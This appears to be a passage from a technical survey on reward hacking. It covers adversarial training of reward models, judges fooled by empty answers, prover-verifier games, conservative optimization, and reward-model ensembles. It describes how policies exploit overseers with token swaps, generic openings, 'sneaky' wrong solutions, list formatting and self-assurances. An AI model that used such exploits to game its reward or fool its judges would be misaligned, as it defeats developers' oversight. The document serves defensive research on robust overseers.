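Tamber and colleagues avoid the need for a second reward model by choosing changes that should not improve a response. A random misspelling doesn't make an answer better, and neither does an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. If a reward model gives the altered response $y'$ a higher score than the original $y$, the training loss adds a penalty:

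$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero if the change lowers the score. The researchers used this loss with character and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps, and inserted sentences. They made each altered text in a single step, which takes much less compute than running a full attack on every training example.

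The paper also tests two other methods. One takes a single step of projected gradient descent on the token embeddings and trains the reward model to rank the altered pair correctly. The other trains the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. A combined version uses every method except paraphrasing.

The attacks in the evaluation were far stronger than the changes used in training. As in the tests described earlier, a search could edit a rejected response up to 512 times to make it outscore the correct one. Inserting a sentence counted as a successful attack if it raised a good response's score at all. The table gives success rates against 3-billion-parameter reward models.

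| Trained against | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding changes | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
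| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Protection transferred best between character edits and gradient-guided swaps. Training on gradient-guided swaps reduced the success of character edits by about 20 points, while training on character edits reduced the success of gradient-guided swaps by only 7. Training on changes to the embeddings helped little, perhaps because no real text could produce the resulting inputs. Training on paraphrases helped least, although it gave the lowest loss on ordinary comparisons.

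No training method gave much protection against swaps proposed by a language model. Combined training reduced their success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%, compared with a drop from 95.3% to 64.7% for gradient-guided swaps. It did raise the average number of edits in successful attacks from about 45 to about 70. Some of these attacks may also be less serious than they look, because a word that fits the context can occasionally improve a sentence. But more attackers can use these swaps, since they need no access to the reward model's weights, and a developer who hardened a reward model only against gradient attacks would leave it open to them.

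Training against one attack can make a model more vulnerable to another. Rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, became slightly easier to fool with edits after training on inserted sentences. The same training made reward models more resistant to every attack in the table, so a result from one kind of scoring model is weak evidence about another.

Raising the penalty for gradient-guided swaps during adversarial training reduced that attack's success rate to 42.0% and the language-model attack's to 89.7%. Average accuracy on two preference benchmarks was only slightly lower, at 62.8% compared with 63.3% without adversarial training.

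Ordinary training data can matter as much as adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model whose developers had trained it on 26 million comparisons, apparently without any adversarial examples. Gradient-guided swaps fooled it 68.3% of the time and language-model swaps 89.7%, making it nearly as resistant as the combined model to the first attack and more resistant to the second. The comparison is rough because a more accurate reward model may start with a wider gap between good and bad responses, which takes more edits to close. An 8-billion-parameter version was easier to fool than the 3-billion one with every attack, so size alone didn't help.

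### Effects on the trained policy

A reward model's resistance to edited text is useful in training only if it also helps against a policy that writes its own responses. Tamber and colleagues tested this by training Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters on ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, using a common reward scale and the same KL penalties. Policies trained on the adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to their starting point, and they diverged less when the adversarial training was stronger.

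A lower divergence could just mean that a policy learned less. To check, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash compare the 8-billion-parameter policies' responses to 1,774 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. With the weaker KL penalty, the policy trained with the medium-strength hardened reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Its average advantages were 0.07 and 0.10 on a scale from −2 to +2, both statistically significant.

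Those gains are modest but not trivial. Training on the ordinary reward model had improved on the untrained policy by 0.29 and 0.21 on the same scale, and hardening added a further gain about a quarter to a half as large in the direct comparison. The main weakness of this evidence is that another language model made the judgments and may share some of the reward models' errors.

Medium-strength and high-strength adversarial training produced policies of similar quality, but the high-strength reward model had a slightly higher loss on ordinary comparisons than even the undefended one. Its advantage over the undefended one must therefore come from something those comparisons don't measure. This would be consistent with the model making fewer errors on the responses that an optimized policy writes.

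### A judge trained on empty answers

Some exploits are so simple that a developer can generate labeled examples without an attacker. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with a collapsed training run. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, usually a generic phrase announcing a solution that never followed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting them even though it had the correct answer for comparison. In experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, a process reward model had rewarded much the same behavior.

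To build a hardened judge, Master-RM, the researchers started with an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. They took 20,000 of the questions, had a language model write a full solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. These sentences typically restate the task and contain no answer, so the researchers could label all 20,000 as wrong without checking them. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined data.

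The test used ten empty responses, such as single punctuation marks and stock openings in several languages. None of the ten appeared in the added data. The table gives the share of these responses that each judge accepted across five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72B, no special training | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, no special training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
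| Same 7B model, trained on the original data | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Ordinary training as a judge produced most of the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added fragments mattered more for the worst case, which is the more important figure for an overseer because a false-acceptance rate of 11.5% is easily enough for reinforcement learning to discover and amplify.

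Adding 20,000 wrong answers to the training data could have made the judge too strict, but its agreement with human graders hardly changed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.90 with the added answers and 0.91 without them. Accuracy fell by half a point on one public test of judges and rose by two points on a harder one.

The near-zero rates were measured on ten fixed responses, not on responses found by searching for ones that fool the hardened judge. Zhao and colleagues also note that they trained only on the openings of solutions. Phrases that usually come near the end, such as a claim to have checked the work, might fool the judge in a similar way, a question they leave to later research.

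### Prover-verifier games

Mathematics problems with known answers make it easy to identify bad responses, even when the mistakes are subtle. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) used 100,000 synthetic grade-school problems and a public dataset to train a *verifier*, which scores solutions without seeing the answer. The verifier is trained against a larger language model, the *prover*, which plays either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

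The game has the min-max structure described earlier. The verifier $v$ moves first, and the helpful prover $h_v$ and sneaky prover $s_v$ choose their best responses to it. The verifier's aim is

$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(v(x,h_v(x)),\,c_h\big) + \ell\big(v(x,s_v(x)),\,c_s\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error, and $c_h$ and $c_s$ are 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. If provers could produce any solution at all, a stable outcome of this game would guarantee that the verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct, and rejects every incorrect solution. Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions of that theorem, so the practical method only approximates it.

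In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then use reinforcement learning to train a new prover against it. Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the mixture of solutions changes between rounds. Keeping old solutions in the mixture helps the verifier recognize tricks that earlier provers used.

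To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers and counted the steps each needed to find an exploit. One attacker maximized the verifier's score, as a policy does in ordinary training. The number of steps generally rose from round to round. When the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth as much compute as the prover, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one. With a thousandth as much, two of the three kinds of attacker kept succeeding until the fourth round.

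Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When the two models were the same size, later rounds didn't make the verifier more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

The attacker's reward also affected what the verifier learned. In one version, the sneaky prover received a fixed penalty for any correct solution, however convincing. It quickly learned to write incorrect solutions but took longer to make them convincing, and successive verifiers did not become consistently harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could separate them without checking the mathematics. In the version that worked better, every solution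 with a below-average verifier score received the same penalty, which pushed both roles toward solutions that looked right.

The method also helped people check solutions. With 45 seconds per solution, they judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but its solutions became hard to follow.

A developer who has the correct answers to a set of problems could use them as the reward instead of the verifier. The verifier's value for training therefore depends on whether it stays robust on problems without known answers. These experiments covered only grade-school mathematics.

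### How much search a hardened overseer withstands

Adv-RM, the combined training of Tamber and colleagues, and the prover-verifier game all made an overseer take longer to fool. A simple model illustrates why it is easier to delay exploitation than to prevent it. Suppose an overseer has 20 exploits, and a policy finds each one by chance once in 20,000 responses. On average, it finds its first exploit after 1,000 responses. If adversarial training removes 12 exploits, the average rises to 2,500, a gain similar to Adv-RM's. Raising it to 10,000 would require removing 18, and a training run of 9,600 responses, like Wang's, would still have a 62% chance of finding at least one of the remaining two.

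Some exploits are easier to find than others, and a policy's behavior changes as it trains. An attacker tends to find the easiest exploits first, so early rounds of adversarial training are more valuable than later ones. The exploits that remain are the ones this attacker was worst at finding, but a policy with a different starting model or reward may find them more easily.

This gives a practical meaning to the 2016 survey's condition that the checking agent be more powerful than the learner. In Adv-RM, the attacker and the final policy started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained for about the same number of GPU-hours. Using the hardened reward model to train a stronger policy, or to train the same policy for much longer, would expose the reward model to more search than the attacker did.

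## Conservative models that score unfamiliar outputs low

Adversarial training depends on confirming that high-scoring responses are bad. A conservative overseer skips this step and gives low scores to outputs unlike its training data. This approach assumes that a high score on such an output is more likely to be an error than a sign of a good output. It will underrate some good outputs, but underestimates usually do less harm than overestimates.

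### Why overestimates do more harm

Suppose a model scores 1,000 designs. One is worth 6, one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 5. If the model underrates the best design, the optimizer picks one worth 5 and loses 1 point. If it overrates the worst design by 6 points, the optimizer picks that one and loses 5. Underrating the worst design has no effect.

A judge that passes too many answers is usually more dangerous than one that passes too few, because a policy writes overrated responses more and more often during training, and the error affects a growing share of its output. The policy writes underrated responses less often, so that error matters less over time, although the policy may never learn that those responses were good.

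Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved that two models with the same mean squared error can lead an optimizer to the best candidate or to the worst. They also proved a guarantee that depends only on overestimates. If a model overrates at most a share $p$ of candidates by more than some margin, and an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of $N$, the chosen candidate falls short of its score by no more than that margin with a probability of at least

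$$1 - Np.$$

If the model badly overestimates one in 100,000 candidates, the probability is at least 99% with 1,000 candidates. The guarantee disappears if it badly overestimates one in 1,000. A model can meet the condition by scoring every doubtful candidate low. However, the theorem assumes a fixed source of candidates, and a policy's outputs keep changing during training.

### Conservative objective models

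Engineers who design proteins, materials or robots often have only data from past experiments and can't test new designs during the search. They commonly train a network to predict a design's quality, then change the design by gradient ascent on the prediction. The optimizer has white-box access to the network.

Suppose a design is a single number $x$ with a true quality of $4x - x^2$, and past experiments cover values from 0 to 1. The best straight-line fit is $3x + \tfrac16$, which is within 0.17 of the truth across that range. Past $x = 1$, the line keeps rising, while true quality peaks at 4 when $x = 2$ and then falls. Fifty ascent steps of 0.06 from $x = 1$ lead to $x = 4$, where the line predicts 12.2 and the true quality is 0.

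Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed the training loss to prevent this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f_\theta(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f_\theta(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f_\theta(x)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary regression error on the data $D$. The second lowers the model's scores at $\mu$, the points that gradient ascent reaches from the data. The third raises scores at the data points, since otherwise the penalty would drag those down too. If the network could set every score independently, the loss would be lowest at

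$$\hat f(x) = y(x) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)} - 1\right).$$

A design that the search reaches twice as often as it appears in the data would then get a score $\alpha$ too low, and a design in the data that the search never reaches would get a score $\alpha$ too high.

Training repeats two steps:

1. Pick a design from the data and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model.
2. Update the model to lower its score at the end of that path, raise its score at the start, and reduce its prediction error at the start.

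Once training is over, the optimizer starts from the best design in the data, takes 50 ascent steps and returns the result.

In the example, the first training searches end between $x = 3$ and $x = 4$, so the model learns to score that region lower. As the curve starts to bend down, later searches stop sooner, and the penalty moves back toward the data. A flexible network could end with a peak just past $x = 1$. The optimizer would then return a design worth about 3 instead of 0, but miss the best one, worth 4.

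The search takes the same number of steps in training and in use because training lowers scores only in the regions its own searches reach. An optimizer that went much further could reach a region where the model still overestimates, though results were fairly stable when Trabucco and colleagues varied the number of steps.

They also proved that the model's average score at the points the optimizer finds is no higher than the average true quality there. The proof assumes that true quality changes at a limited rate, that the network behaves like an extremely wide one, and that $\alpha$ is large enough. The bound applies only to the average, so the model can still overrate individual designs. The practical method doesn't check whether $\alpha$ is large enough. It adjusts $\alpha$ so that the average score at the points the optimizer finds exceeds the average on the data by at most a chosen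 gap $\tau$, whether or not true quality rises that much.

The researchers tested conservative models on seven tasks, scoring each method by the best of its 128 proposed designs. Conservative models were best, or within one standard deviation of the best, on four tasks. A competing method matched that count, but its average score was 0.745, compared with 0.985 for conservative models. Gradient ascent on the mean of an ensemble had the second-highest average, 0.852. About half of the gap between it and conservative models came from one task, a controller for a simulated hopping robot.

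The benefit varied by task. In designing the body of a four-legged robot called Ant, plain gradient ascent scored 0.293, well below the 0.565 of the best design in the data. On a DNA-binding task, plain gradient ascent scored 0.977, slightly above the conservative model's 0.945, so there was little overestimation to prevent.

### Later work on design optimization

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, compared 25 methods on five tasks. Conservative models still beat plain gradient ascent on the two robot-body tasks, scoring 0.916 against 0.273 on Ant and 0.949 against 0.853 on the other. But newer methods had the best average ranks. The researchers' own method ranked first. It learns from paths of gradually improving designs within the data. The second-ranked method learns to rank designs instead of predicting their values.

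Both approaches have theoretical support. Qian and colleagues proved that, for several kinds of optimizer, a model needs to be accurate only at the points the optimizer visits. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) derived tighter error bounds for ranking than for regression, because a regression model is also trained to predict the exact values of poor designs.

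In Ma and Zhao's experiments with 432 fitted models, ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict how much quality was lost by trusting a model's choice. The rank correlation between $R^2$, a standard accuracy measure, and this loss was as low as 0.33. When they instead tested a sample of each model's own top picks, the correlation with this loss was between 0.80 and 0.94 using 120 rounds of testing. This supports measuring an overseer's validity on the outputs that optimization selects.

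A simpler conservative method leaves the model unchanged and restricts the search. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) rejects any wing shape that is too far from its 20 nearest neighbors in the training data.

### Pessimistic rewards from last-layer features

AdvPO, one of the baselines in the tests of SignCert-PO, applies a similar idea to language models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write a reward model's score as $\hat\phi \cdot e$, with $\hat\phi$ for the last layer's weights and $e$ for the response's features. The training data determine the weights precisely for features that many responses share, but only roughly for rare ones. If $M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$ sums up the features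 of all training responses, the uncertainty of a score is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e},$$

where $b$ sets the size of the confidence region. Suppose there are two features, and $M$ has 10,000 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with only the first feature has an uncertainty of $0.01b$, and one with only the second has $0.5b$, which is 50 times as much.

AdvPO trains the policy against the least favorable weights in that region. To avoid excessive pessimism, it measures the policy against a set of acceptable reference responses. If $g$ is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the references, the policy's worst-case lead over the references is

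$$\hat\phi\cdot g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

This penalty is milder than one based on each response's own uncertainty, because the unusual features of different responses can cancel out in the average. Ono and colleagues object that a single worst case for the whole policy can't distinguish responses with reliable rewards from those with unreliable ones. AdvPO also needs the reward model's training data to compute $M$, which developers often lack for models they didn't train.

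In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, gold reward eventually fell under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while proxy reward kept rising. With AdvPO, gold reward stayed high and the policy stayed closer to its starting point. The researchers then trained on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human raters compare the results. On summarization, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18%. When PPO also used the reference responses, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, so much of its advantage on that task came from the references rather than from pessimism about the reward.

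### Minimum values for unsupported tokens

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) looks for unfamiliar text one token at a time. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train the reward model to predict the next token in its own preference data as well as to score responses. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability it gives to token $a$ after text $s$. The value of choosing that token, meaning the reward the policy can expect from then on, is

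$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \beta(a\mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the text with $a$ added, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. A policy that uses only supported tokens gets the same values as in ordinary training. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages any departure from the starting policy, even toward responses that the reward model can score well.

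Whether a response was supported predicted the proxy's errors. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons with supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those with unsupported ones, which is not far above chance.

Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. Gold reward kept rising with BSPO at every proxy size, but it eventually fell with most of the other methods, which included a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. Those declines coincided with a sharp increase in unsupported tokens. BSPO also avoided the decline at KL divergences where the KL penalty failed to prevent it.

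BSPO provably converges to the supported policy with the highest proxy reward, which may not have the highest gold reward. The proxy still got about a quarter of the supported comparisons wrong, and a confidently wrong answer can consist entirely of common tokens.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a KL penalty in image generation but apply it to only about 10% of images. To choose them, the method compares the training reward with two other reward models. Let $w(x)$ be the share of a batch that image $x$ outscores under the training reward, and $w_1(x)$ and $w_2(x)$ the shares under the other two. The uncertainty is

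$$U(x) = w(x) - \tfrac12\big(w_1(x) + w_2(x)\big).$$

An image that outscores 95% of the batch under the training reward, but only 30% and 20% under the others, has an uncertainty of 0.70. An image that the training reward underrates has a negative uncertainty, so GARDO penalizes only likely overestimates. It also resets the reference model during training and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

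The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number and arrangement. PickScore and HPSv3 are preference models that were not used in training.

| Method | GenEval (training reward) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
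| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the training reward of the run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage to the held-out scores. Both scores still ended slightly below the untrained model's, whereas the universal penalty raised them. As in the RSA-FT tests, learned models produce the held-out scores.

### What caution costs

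A penalty on unfamiliar outputs can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose a new kind of answer deserves a score of 2 and a familiar one deserves 1, and the overseer estimates both correctly. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the overseer subtracts 1.5 points from the new answer for uncertainty, the advantages become −0.25 and +0.25, and training suppresses the better answer.

Each method has its own way of setting how much of this to accept.

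| Method | Main settings | More cautious when |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative objective models | Allowed gap $\tau$ between scores at search endpoints and on the data | The gap is smaller |
| AdvPO | Size $b$ of the confidence region; choice of reference responses | The region is larger |
| BSPO | Probability below which a token counts as unsupported | The cutoff is higher |
| GARDO | Share of images penalized; strength of the penalty; frequency of resets | More images get a stronger penalty, with fewer resets |

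BSPO needs a cutoff in practice because language models almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero.

He et al. tested how much caution limits what a model can learn. They trained image generators on prompts that asked for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. Before this training, the model drew the right number 1% of the time. Training with a strong KL penalty on every image raised this to 9%, and training without a penalty raised it to 28%. GARDO, which applies the penalty selectively, reached 38%, so its penalty didn't prevent the generator from learning something new.

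A cautious method can miss much better results. On the Ant task, an evolutionary search with no conservative term averaged 1.71 in the comparison by Qian and colleagues, nearly twice the conservative model's 0.92. But the search's scores varied widely between runs, and on the other robot-body task it did worse than the best design in the data. In one SignCert-PO test, a single run with a 3-billion-parameter summarization policy, BSPO did much worse than unprotected training and may also have been too cautious.

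Better settings can't remove the trade-off completely. Lyu and colleagues show that some error remains no matter how a model learns from fixed data, and that this error depends on how far the best designs are from those data. Qian and colleagues describe families of functions for which a model can learn almost every value accurately from a reasonable number of samples, yet no algorithm can use those samples to find a point close to the optimum.

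## Ensembles of reward models

GARDO compares three reward models to find images that one of them overrates. An ensemble also uses several reward models. Each model scores every response, and a fixed rule combines the scores into one reward. This helps only if the models make different mistakes.

### Ways to combine scores

Suppose $k$ models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The most common rules are

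$$R_{\text{mean}} = \mu, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \mu - \lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. The table applies them to an honest answer and three hacks, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Response | Three models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Hack that fools one model | 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
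| Hack that fools one model badly | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Hack that fools all three | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The first model alone would score every hack above the honest answer. All three rules reject the hack that it scores 2.0. When it scores a hack 3.0, its error outweighs the other two models' correct scores in the mean, but the other two rules still reject the hack. Those two rules would also reject an excellent answer if only the first model scored it highly. No rule rejects the hack that all three models score highly, because its scores don't distinguish it from a very good answer.

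Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model might score every response to a prompt 5 points higher than the others do. Its score would then almost never be the lowest, so it would rarely affect the result. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two responses' scores in each training pair toward zero.

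### Optimizing against a combined score

An optimizer with white-box access can climb a combined score just as it climbs a single model's. The mean and the penalized mean are differentiable wherever the models disagree at all, and the minimum is differentiable except at ties. The gradient of the penalized mean is

$$\nabla(\mu - \lambda s) = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{r_i - \mu}{s}\right)\nabla r_i.$$

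For the hack with scores of 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights in parentheses are −0.41, 1.65 and 1.76, so the optimizer changes the hack mainly to raise the scores from the two models that still score it low. If the ensemble uses the minimum score, the optimizer follows the gradient of the lowest-scoring model until another becomes the lowest. Choosing one model at random for each score gives the same expected reward as the mean, so it adds noise without changing the average optimization pressure.

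An ensemble can still leave the optimizer fewer errors to exploit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the variance of the averaged error. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac1k + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right).$$

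The linear example from earlier follows the same formula, with $\sigma^2 = 4$ for the squared length of each overseer's error and $\rho$ for the cosine between two errors. With one overseer, the error accounts for 80% of the rise in proxy reward. Averaging five overseers with unrelated errors lowers that share to 44%, and a step of length $d$ raises true reward by $0.75d$ instead of $0.45d$. At a cosine of 0.5, averaging five overseers lowers the share only to 71%, and adding more cannot lower it below 67%.

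Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the highest-scoring of $K$ responses can be overrated. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, excluding any error shared by all responses to the prompt. For normal errors, $v$ is the variance of the averaged error. A single model choosing among 16 responses has the same bound as five models with unrelated errors choosing among about a million. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reach that bound at only about 100 responses.

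### Early experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They adapted the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

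In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when some labels were flipped. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean of the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or penalizing the variance prevented it.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, this took a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered performance. When the labels were noisy, training on the mean increased the variance among the five models about 2.5 times, while training with the variance penalty increased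 it about 20%. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved toward responses that only some of the models overrated.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

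All 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models that shared a pretraining run also tended to overrate each other's top-ranked responses. In best-of-$n$ summarization with the largest models, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and a separate language-model judge also favored ensembles over single models.

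But some hacks fooled every member of the pretraining ensembles:

- When policies trained to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries trained for overall quality doubled in length and copied more from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which left them with fewer claims to get wrong.

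Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but a policy can move far from that boundary, to responses where every member makes the same mistake.

The choice of rule mattered less in their tests than in those of Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. A penalty for disagreement can even make results worse, as it did on summarization in the SignCert-PO tests.

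Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five reward models to choose among 32 solutions to each grade-school math problem. Taking the mean selected a correct solution for 10% of the test problems. The other methods did so for between 7.5% and 10.8%, with no clear difference from the mean. Only 3% of the policy's attempts were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish the methods. Using all five models improved accuracy by about three percentage points over the average single model.

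### Convergence to the truth or to a shared bias

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved what happens as an ensemble grows. Suppose a developer draws $n$ reward models independently from the distribution of possible training runs and averages their scores. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward over all possible runs and $r^*$ the gold reward. If all rewards are bounded, the optimal policy $\pi_n$ for the ensemble satisfies

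$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\bar r}}[r^*]\,\Big| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\pi_{\bar r}$ is the optimal policy for $\bar r$ and the outer average is over training runs. If the models are unbiased, $\bar r$ equals $r^*$, and the policy's gold reward approaches the best achievable under the same KL penalty. If they share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

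The earlier flawed style, which starts at one response in a thousand, illustrates both cases at $\beta = 0.1$. If each model's error on the style averages zero across training runs, with a standard deviation of one point, the averaged error of 25 models is typically about 0.2 points. An overestimate of that size raises the style's frequency only to 0.7%. But if every training run overrates the style by one point, the policy uses it 96% of the time, however many models the developer adds.

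The $1/\sqrt n$ rate means that halving the bound takes four times as many models. A developer can't work out how many models are enough from the rate alone, because $C$ can be huge when the KL penalty is weak. For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem's worst-case constant contains the factor $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, which is about 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

### A crowd of evaluators

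In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested whether several evaluators could prevent a collapse in accuracy they had seen with one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K without reference answers. The model judged its own solutions, and the reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, as solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was right.

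The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The policy had found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators gave high scores to.

Averaging log-probabilities is already more cautious than averaging probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average log-probability corresponds to a probability of 0.31, whereas the average probability is 0.75. So a single evaluator that firmly rejected the wrong solutions would have lowered the reward considerably. The result fits the biased case of the theorem, though the researchers didn't measure the evaluators' average bias or try the minimum.

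Giving a single evaluator a small share of the correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the training problems and declined only slightly with 1%.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

Measurements of judges on fixed test questions suggest that shared errors are common. A panel's *effective size* is the number of judges with independent errors whose average would have the same variance:

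$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

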